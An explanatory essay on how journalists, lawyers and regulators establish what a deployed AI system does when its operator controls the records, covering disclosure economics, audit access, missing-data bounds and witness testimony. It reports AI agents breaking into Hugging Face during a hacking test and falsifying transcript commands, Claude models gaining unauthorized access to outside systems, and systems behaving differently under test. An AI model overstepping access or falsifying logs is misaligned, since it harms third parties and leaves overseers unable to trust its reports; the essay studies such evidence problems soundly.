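# How outsiders establish what a deployed AI system does when its operator controls the evidence

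## What outsiders are trying to establish, and how operators restrict the evidence

Armies, insurers, carmakers, online platforms and AI companies run AI systems and also keep the records of what those systems do. They can withhold logs, test results and internal reviews. Journalists, lawyers, regulators, doctors and human rights investigators who want to know how such a system behaves often have to rely on other evidence, such as witness accounts, hospital records, leaked files and tests they run from outside.

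In an invented case, a woman asks her health insurer to pay for three weeks of rehabilitation after a hip operation. Forty minutes later the insurer refuses by email, giving "not medically necessary" as the reason. A newspaper has reported that the company bought software that scores claims, and she suspects that a bad score led to the refusal. The insurer has a log that would show whether the software ran on her claim, what score it gave and how long an employee had the file open, but she has only the email.

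The insurer is the operator, meaning the organization that runs the AI system and holds its records. The woman is an affected party, meaning a person affected by the system's output or by a decision based on it. An outsider is anyone trying to learn how the system behaves without the operator's free cooperation. The woman, her lawyer and a reporter are all outsiders, and a regulator often is too.

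The software in her case would be a decision-support system, which ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides. Armies use such systems too. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through from a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows an analyst whose software rates a man 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the enemy army. The fictional military treats anyone rated 7 or above as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating, which formally makes the decision a human one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. Because of that tendency, a person's approval is weak evidence of what drove the decision.

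### Six levels of claim

An outsider may want to show any of six things about the refused claim, and each needs its own proof.

1. Event: something happened to the affected party. The email proves it.
2. Responsibility: a particular body did it. Correspondence showing that the insurer, and no outside contractor, took the decision would prove it.
3. Use of AI: the system ran in this case. A log entry bearing the claim's number would prove it.
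4. Output: the system produced a particular result. The stored score would prove it, together with a record showing that nobody changed it afterwards.
5. Causal effect: the output made a difference. Proof would be good evidence that the insurer would have paid the same claim had its employee never seen the score.
6. Rate: this happens with a certain frequency. Proof would take a count of such refusals and a count of all the claims that the software scored.

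Proof at one level is not proof at the next. A purchase contract shows that the insurer owns the software, but not that the software ran on this claim. A log can show that the software gave the claim a terrible score, but the employee might have refused it anyway. Outsiders also do not have to take the levels in order. Refusal rates from before and after the software arrived can be evidence of its effect even if nobody outside has seen any scores.

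In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could prove the break-in by itself. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. The number of agents took longer to establish. Earlier accounts described one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure of roughly 700 agents came from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read material from inside OpenAI. The reported motive also changed. The Decoder had described an attempt to steal test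 solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked.

The operator's own records also needed checking. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, in some cases by substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but it means that a released log may not be enough to establish what the system did.

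### How operators restrict the evidence

The simplest restriction is secrecy. An army classifies its targeting software, or an insurer calls its scoring formula a trade secret. Public bodies that test AI can also withhold their findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, that US officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing unit, to pause public reports of its model reviews.

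Operators use contract terms to restrict the outsiders who do get access. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

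Operators can redact evidence from a report after the outsider has seen it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose this because it had secured the right to do so. Without that right, an evaluator would have to publish a report that looked complete even though evidence was missing.

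Delay restricts the evidence even when nobody intends it to. METR first visited OpenAI's offices at the end of July 2026 and received a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on its third visit, in mid-August. METR praised the company's willingness to share, but a report published after the first visit would have used less complete evidence.

An operator can also release only favorable cases. The insurer might pick fifty refusals that independent doctors upheld and publish only those. This is selective disclosure, in which a party that knows what all the evidence contains releases some of it and withholds the rest.

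Finally, a system can behave differently when somebody tests it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites this case as a warning about relying on tests done before deployment.

Operators don't cause every gap in the record. Human Rights Watch distinguishes institutional opacity, such as classified information, from technical opacity, where a system leaves no human-readable trace of its reasoning. An insurer could disclose its whole log and still be unable to explain the score. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* advises reporters to work backwards from the harm to the system, but warns that the records they need may already have been lost through deleted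 messages and failed servers.

### Counting, comparing and weighing

Suppose the insurer's software scores 10,000 claims in a year, of which 9,000 are valid and 1,000 are not. It flags 450 of the valid claims and 800 of the invalid ones. A patients' association collects 45 stories of valid claims that the software flagged. The association can't calculate a rate from these stories without the denominator, the total number of cases from which they came.

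The choice of denominator also matters. Dividing the 450 wrong flags by all 9,000 valid claims gives the false positive rate, 5 percent. Dividing the same 450 by the 1,250 flags gives 36 percent, the share of flags that were wrong. Both figures are correct, but the insurer will probably quote the lower one. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, argued that its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in every group. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has settled the criterion.

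If the association has 60 members and 45 of them had a valid claim flagged, the rate among members is 75 percent, fifteen times the true rate. It is this high because people joined when something had gone wrong. This is selection bias, which arises when a case's outcome affects its chance of entering the sample. The insurer's fifty hand-picked refusals are biased in the opposite direction.

Suppose the insurer introduces the software office by office, so that 2,000 claims go through it and 2,000 similar claims do not. Employees refuse 400 of the scored claims (20 percent) and 200 of the others (10 percent). To measure this difference, an outsider must know each claim's exposure, meaning whether the AI system was used on it. An outsider who guesses, and misclassifies a random quarter of each group, will find refusal rates of 17.5 and 12.5 percent. The measured gap is then 5 percentage points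 instead of 10, even though no one has been dishonest.

The unscored claims provide an estimate of the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the AI system. On that basis, the insurer would have refused about 200 of the 400 claims anyway. If the software never leads an employee to approve a claim they would otherwise have refused, it accounts for the other 200. These figures cannot show whether the claim of the woman with the hip operation would have been refused anyway. The estimate also depends on the two sets of claims being alike. If the insurer sent its most doubtful claims to the software, employees would refuse a larger share of those claims even if they ignored every score.

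In a single case, outsiders can use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If 60 percent of refusals involving the software go out within an hour, against 6 percent of refusals without it, the woman's forty-minute refusal has a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the software ran on her claim should move to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent. Whether that is enough depends on the forum, since a criminal court demands stronger proof than a United Nations fact-finding mission. If the insurer uses the same template for every refusal, the email's wording has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The insurer's silence also has a ratio, which depends on how often operators with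 nothing to hide stay silent too.

### How much access auditors get

Auditors commonly distinguish levels of access by what they can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some inside information, such as internal documents and evaluation procedures. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Vadlamani and colleagues place outside researchers and ordinary users at the black-box level, trusted third-party auditors at gray-box, regulators at gray- or white-box, and the company's own staff at white-box.

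How much each level of access helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what the networks could see, how many queries they had and how large they were. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor mostly needs outputs for this task because group averages are calculated from them.

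Their second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The classifiers were toy models with five inputs, so the exact figures should not transfer to an insurer's system, but the reason for the failure probably does. A "no" taken from another customer's file looks the same as a genuine "no" unless the auditor already knows how the model ought to respond. So an outsider limited to queries can measure unequal treatment fairly well if the operator answers honestly, but has little means of checking that it does.

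Access to a model's internals does not solve every problem either. In a third task, detecting lies by language models, auditing networks with the fullest access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The model is also only part of what an operator deploys. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI examined the model and 3 percent examined the full system. A wrong refusal could start with a mistyped diagnosis code, or with a screen that shows the employee the score and hides the doctor's letter.

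Outside access to the most advanced AI models is often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators also typically get limited technical information and time.

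A few evaluators now see much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its results. Such access can change what an outsider is able to conclude. METR used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

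Even when an operator invites outside investigators, it sets the terms. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, seven agreed questions and a period of study that OpenAI had defined. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved. METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

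A company can also refuse a test altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined when a British safety institute wanted to test its latest model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results.

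All these arrangements concern AI companies that have given some outsiders access. A patient usually cannot send even one query to her insurer's software, and a family whose house an army has bombed usually cannot query the army's software either. They and the people who investigate on their behalf turn to other kinds of evidence, which they use to support different levels of claim.

| Kind of evidence | Levels of claim it aims at |
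|---|---|
| Testimony from affected people | Event, responsibility, use of AI |
| Medical evidence from individual patients | Event, causal effect |
| Comparisons of populations before and after a system arrives | Causal effect, rate |
| Leaks and insider accounts | Responsibility, use of AI, output, rate |
| Satellite images and weapon remains | Event, responsibility |
| Device logs and reverse engineering | Event, use of AI, output |
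| Planted tests (inputs an outsider makes to reveal the system's behavior) | Output, causal effect, rate |
| Incident databases and compulsory reports | Event, use of AI, rate |

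## What can be inferred from silence and partial disclosure

The insurer that refused the woman's rehabilitation has not said whether its software scored her claim. How much this silence counts against it depends on how often insurers with nothing to hide stay silent too. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) describe conditions under which silence damages an operator as much as the worst evidence it could hold.

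### The unraveling argument

Imagine five insurers whose software wrongly flags 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of valid claims. Each insurer knows its own rate, can prove it at no cost and wants patients to think it is low. Patients know the five rates but not which insurer has which.

1. If all five stay silent, a patient can only assume the average, 6 percent. The insurers with rates of 2 and 4 percent look worse than they are, so they publish.
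2. The silent insurers now have rates of 6, 8 and 10 percent, and patients assume 8. The insurer at 6 percent gains by publishing.
3. Two silent insurers remain, and patients assume 9 percent. The insurer at 8 percent publishes.
4. Only the worst insurer is still silent, so patients can work out that its rate is 10 percent.

Economists call this process unraveling. No one forces insurers to disclose anything, but the worst insurer gains nothing by staying silent, and any other insurer would lose by it. The argument assumes that outsiders can verify the evidence, that releasing it is free, and that everyone knows the operator has it, but each of these assumptions often fails for AI operators.

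### Where the premises fail

Grossman and Milgrom assume that an operator can withhold evidence but can't fake it. That assumption may not hold for AI companies, because a published error rate is often the company's own account of a test that no outsider watched. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It proposes a level of auditing that could rule out significant deception by the company, but says it is not yet feasible. Even an honest test result can mislead if the system behaves differently under test. A good operator also gains less from publishing a true number when a bad operator can publish a flattering one, so silence is weaker evidence that an operator is bad.

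Publishing evidence also has a cost. Someone must remove patients' names from the records, the release may lead to lawsuits, and competitors can read it. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyzed how such costs affect what companies disclose. Suppose operators' quality runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely, and publishing costs an amount c on the same scale. Operators below some threshold t stay silent, and outsiders assume that each silent operator has the group's average quality, t/2. An operator at the threshold gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst fifth of operators silent, and a cost of 0.5 keeps them all silent.

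Disclosure can cause real harm, though operators have an obvious motive to exaggerate it. Goyal and colleagues point out that even an outsider who can only send queries may be able to extract a model's training data or use its answers to build a copy. To test an operator's claim of harm, an outsider can check whether it publishes equally sensitive material when the news is good. An insurer that advertises its accuracy figures in good years but calls them a trade secret in bad ones is probably withholding them for some other reason.

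Secrecy law can make silence uninformative. If a law bars an army from discussing its targeting software, the army will be silent whether the software works well or badly, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Silence becomes informative if officials can lift the secrecy and do so for successes. An army may also not want everyone to know that its software is accurate, since it may prefer that its enemy misjudge what the software can do.

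Sometimes an operator is silent about an incident because it hasn't found it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In early August, an outsider would have been wrong to take the company's silence about further incidents as proof that there were none, or as a sign that it was hiding the fourth.

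The argument also holds only if the audience notices silence and assumes the worst. Alan Mathios tested this on salad dressing in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before US law required nutrition labels, every low-fat dressing in the study carried one and most of the fattier dressings did not, roughly as the theory predicts. But when labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost significant market share, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings without labels. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found something similar in laboratory games, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who received no information were not suspicious enough of the players who had withheld it.

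### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the operator has evidence. In this version, the scale still runs from 0 to 1, publication is free again, and each operator has evidence of its own quality with probability p. Outsiders know p, but they can't tell an operator that has no evidence from one that is hiding it.

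The silent operators are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all operators have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share pt have evidence that puts them below the threshold t, and their average quality is t/2. Across both groups, the average quality of a silent operator is

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

An operator exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it a rating of t, and silence, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

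(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

The solution is both the point below which operators hide their evidence and the quality that an outsider should assume on meeting silence.

| Probability that an operator has evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of silent operators that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When half of operators have evidence, most of the silent ones have none to disclose, and an outsider should rate them only a little below the overall average of 0.5. When 99 percent have it, nine in ten silent operators are withholding unfavorable evidence. Operators' quality is the same in every row, so silence is a worse sign only because a silent operator is less likely to lack evidence.

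A rule that makes operators keep records can help outsiders even if it doesn't require operators to publish them. It makes operators more likely to have evidence, so silence looks worse and operators with middling results have more reason to disclose them. Courts that hold missing evidence against a party reason similarly, though under their own rules.

A record-keeping rule strengthens inferences from silence only for the records it covers. An insurer's software probably stores its scores automatically, so the insurer almost certainly has the score for any given claim. It has an error rate only if someone has gone back and checked which refusals were wrong, which may never have happened. Its refusal to release one patient's score is therefore stronger evidence against it than its failure to publish an error rate. If the law merely requires the insurer to keep the results of any checks it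 runs, it can avoid bad results by not running any. The law would have to require the checks to make it more likely that an error rate exists.

### Bounds on what the withheld cases could contain

Operators often release only part of the evidence. Suppose the insurer made 10,000 decisions and released 8,000 of them, and independent doctors found that 160 of those, or 2 percent, were wrong. The insurer would like the public to conclude that its error rate for all 10,000 decisions is 2 percent.

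The economist Charles Manski, in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), starts from what the data imply if one assumes nothing about the missing cases. The 2,000 withheld decisions could all be right or all be wrong, so between 160 and 2,160 of the 10,000 decisions are errors, a rate of 1.6 to 21.6 percent. The width of this range, 20 percentage points, is the share of decisions withheld. Releasing 800,000 decisions out of a million would leave it just as wide. If 2 percent of the released decisions were wrong, the insurer would have to release about 97 percent of all decisions to bring the upper limit below 5 percent.

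To narrow the range, an outsider has to add an assumption or obtain more evidence.

| What the outsider adds | True error rate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6% to 21.6% | No assumption about the withheld cases |
| Withheld decisions are at least as error-prone as released ones | 2% to 21.6% | Fails if, for instance, the insurer withheld easy cases to protect privacy |
| Withheld decisions are wrong at most five times as often | 1.6% to 3.6% | Someone has to justify the figure of five |
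| Withheld decisions are just like released ones | 2% | Assumes there was no selective disclosure |
| An auditor checks 200 withheld decisions picked at random and finds 12 errors | About 2.3% to 3.6%, with 95 percent confidence | The insurer must grant access, and readers must trust the auditor |

The stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is, a pattern Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The insurer's own figure of 2 percent needs the strongest assumption in the table, which is also the one outsiders have most reason to doubt when an operator chooses what to release. The auditor's sample narrows the range more than the assumption about five times the error rate does, and it doesn't require anyone to guess how the insurer chose or require the insurer to publish any files.

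Outsiders can raise the lower limit on a system's error rate without access to the operator's records. If an insurer's system has made 10,000 decisions and an appeals body has correctly overturned 300 of them, at least 3 percent were wrong, whatever the insurer withholds. The upper limit is harder to lower from outside, because that requires proof that withheld decisions were right.

It is easy to mistake missing data for good news. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing, partly from a survey about use of its model Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted one missing response as a negative. If nine people out of ten answer no and one doesn't answer, the share who would say yes is either 0 or 10 percent, and counting the missing answer as a no assumes it is 0.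 A single answer matters more in a small survey, and METR also criticized the sample size.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Relying on the lack of reports is also an inference from silence, but it is stronger than most because the model was on sale to the public, so Anthropic did not control what its users said, and many of them would have had reason to announce such a result.

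### Cruise and the omission that regulators did not notice

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told them. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, drew on more than 200,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The staff who attended had planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings a poor internet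 connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. That last finding calls for some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, though much of the rest was unflattering to the company.

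Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, saying Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from the federal regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

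Unraveling and Dye's threshold could not have helped the officials at those first meetings. Both assume the outsider notices the operator's silence, but the officials had what looked like a complete account of a crash, in which a human driver had hit the woman first. Worst-case bounds would not have helped either, because they require knowing how much is missing. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

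A more specific question, such as "What did the car do between first contact and the moment someone switched it off?", might have exposed the gap. Because that question covers the whole period, Cruise would have had to describe the dragging, openly refuse to answer, or lie. Officials could have noticed a refusal, and lying to a federal regulator can be a crime.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

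A reader of a redacted document can at least see that something is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a redacted public version and a fuller internal version. The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

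Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version, and assumed the redacted parts resembled the rest, would have overestimated the monitoring.

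The redactions don't show that Anthropic was trying to look better. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says it instead gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The security argument is plausible for monitoring in particular, since an account of how a model escaped detection could help someone else escape it. But such an account also reveals a weakness in the monitoring. A company that honestly removes whatever could help an attacker will therefore remove more unfavorable evidence than favorable evidence, and the public version will look too favorable even if every redaction is justified.

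Some redactions may have been broader than necessary. Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticized the company for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A review by the company's own model is hardly independent, but Anthropic's concession went against its own interest.

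Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check before publication. But when a company can block reviews, the absence of a critical one is weak evidence that evaluators found nothing to criticize. The veto doesn't make a published critical review less credible, because the company could have blocked it.

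A public statement can be true and still omit information readers need. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the effect at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveats that this was more likely too high than too low and that a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97.

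Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of that speedup, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike the officials at Cruise's meetings, readers therefore knew where the gaps were and which ones mattered. They still could not check the reasoning, and METR said they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

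## Testimony from people affected by the system

People affected by an AI system can usually say what happened to them, when it happened and what the operator told them. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for her rehabilitation, for example, knows what her surgeon ordered, when the refusal arrived and how well she can walk. Gene Lokken's estate has similar evidence in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer. Lokken went into hospital in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth later stopped paying for his care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company accepts that his medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover the services he received after its denial, but it denies that it used its nH Predict software to make the decision.

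Affected people usually can't tell whether software ran on their case or what it produced. Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that employees refused to show patients and doctors their nH Predict reports, calling the information proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this too. In a report on algorithmic pay from the TUC (2026), Britain's trade union federation, a driver using the pseudonym Simo complains that "it's not clear how much the company is taking."

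People who can't see inside a system guess how it works. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where an Uber driver wondered whether the app was ignoring drivers who had just turned down two jobs. A driver can see that no jobs are arriving, but that also happens on quiet evenings.

An interviewer has to record separately what a witness saw, what someone told them and what they concluded. If a woman says a computer refused her claim, the interviewer should ask how she knows. She may only have read about the software in the newspaper. But if an employee told her on the phone that "the system gives you five days," she has some evidence that the software ran, and the interviewer can try to find that employee.

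### How interviewers test an account

Interviewers start with open questions, such as "What happened that night?", because a question that supplies details can change the answer. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked them to estimate the speeds. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question said the cars had "smashed" into each other, and 31.8 when it said they had "contacted" each other. Similarly, asking "When did the AI reject your claim?" may lead people to mention an AI when they had never thought one was involved.

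Interviewers question witnesses separately. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people different videos of the same event and let them believe they had watched the same one. After the pairs talked, 71 percent of the witnesses reported something they could only have learned from their partner. Two independent accounts that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 have a combined ratio of 25, but if the second witness is repeating the first, the ratio is still 5. Witnesses may already have talked to each other before they are interviewed, so interviewers also ask them whom they have talked to and what they have read.

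Recording testimony early helps because memories fade and witnesses hear other people's versions. A dated recording also shows whether an account has changed. If a witness described an event before anyone had reported that AI was involved, those reports cannot have shaped the description.

The most useful details are ones that other evidence could contradict, such as a route, a time or a hospital admission. Honest witnesses often make small errors. Near-identical wording from several witnesses is more worrying, since it may mean they rehearsed.

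Witnesses may also fear reprisal. A driver can lose work for talking, and someone in a war zone can face arrest. Interviewers can reduce the danger by storing names separately from statements and agreeing in advance on what they will publish. Binns and colleagues removed drivers' names from the data and scrambled the ID numbers so that the drivers' own organization could identify them but the researchers could not. Anonymity makes testimony harder to check, because other outsiders can't question the witness or look for a motive to exaggerate. A claim for compensation is such a motive, but most people an operator has really harmed also have such a claim.

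### The strike at Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a laborer, was heading home from work at an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. US helicopter fire killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right hand. The US public radio network NPR reported his account that December in *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019), for which it also interviewed residents and medical staff.

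The military rejected his claim. According to Michigan Public (2020), a spokesman said the van had accelerated toward a helicopter and the men had then run toward the compound without raising their hands. The military classed the men as enemy combatants, although they had not opened fire and it had found no evidence of weapons. It called the evidence of civilian harm "not credible," partly because photographs lacked metadata, the information a camera stores about when and where it took a picture. According to Just Security's *A New Standard for Evidence of Civilian Harm*, the military appears never to have required metadata before.

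NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) analyzes a redacted copy of the military's 2020 assessment, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit. Barakat had said that nothing was on the road ahead of the van and that something suddenly hit the van. The assessment placed the warning shots about 15 meters in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Troops had already watched the van travel 165 meters and had not tried to stop it.

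Other official claims also weakened. A US official had cited initial reports that the van fired on helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the assessment could not determine what they were. Its author recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but US Central Command later found no record of one. The military had questioned the truthfulness of NPR's sources but apparently never contacted Barakat.

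The timing of the warning shots is the best corroboration of Barakat's account because it came from the military, which had no reason to help him. The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that represents civilian victims, has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts support his description of his work but don't show where he was that night. According to the assessment, troops fired two earlier volleys near the village to keep people indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning. Both could be true if the van was still too far away for them to see the volleys.

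None of this evidence showed that AI had played a part. That became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, named after the Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze surveillance images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article mainly about Maven in Somalia, recounts the book's finding that Maven's software detected a vehicle US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Barakat could not have known this from inside the van, and NPR's 2023 reconstruction doesn't mention software, even though NPR had the military's own assessment.

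Manson's account is evidence that the military used AI and that the software detected a vehicle. It does not show that the software classed the men as hostile, and the public accounts attribute that judgment to people. It also does not establish whether the strike would have happened without the software, since troops might have noticed the van moments later as it drove toward them. The detection log might help answer that, but the military has not published even the results of a second review it opened after NPR's investigation.

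### When affected people hold the records

Families of chatbot users can sometimes read exactly what the system said. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for wrongful death and defective design. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, informed him about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They have his conversations with ChatGPT, so they can prove that he used an AI system and what it wrote.

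In its defense, filed in November 2025, OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use by getting around safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

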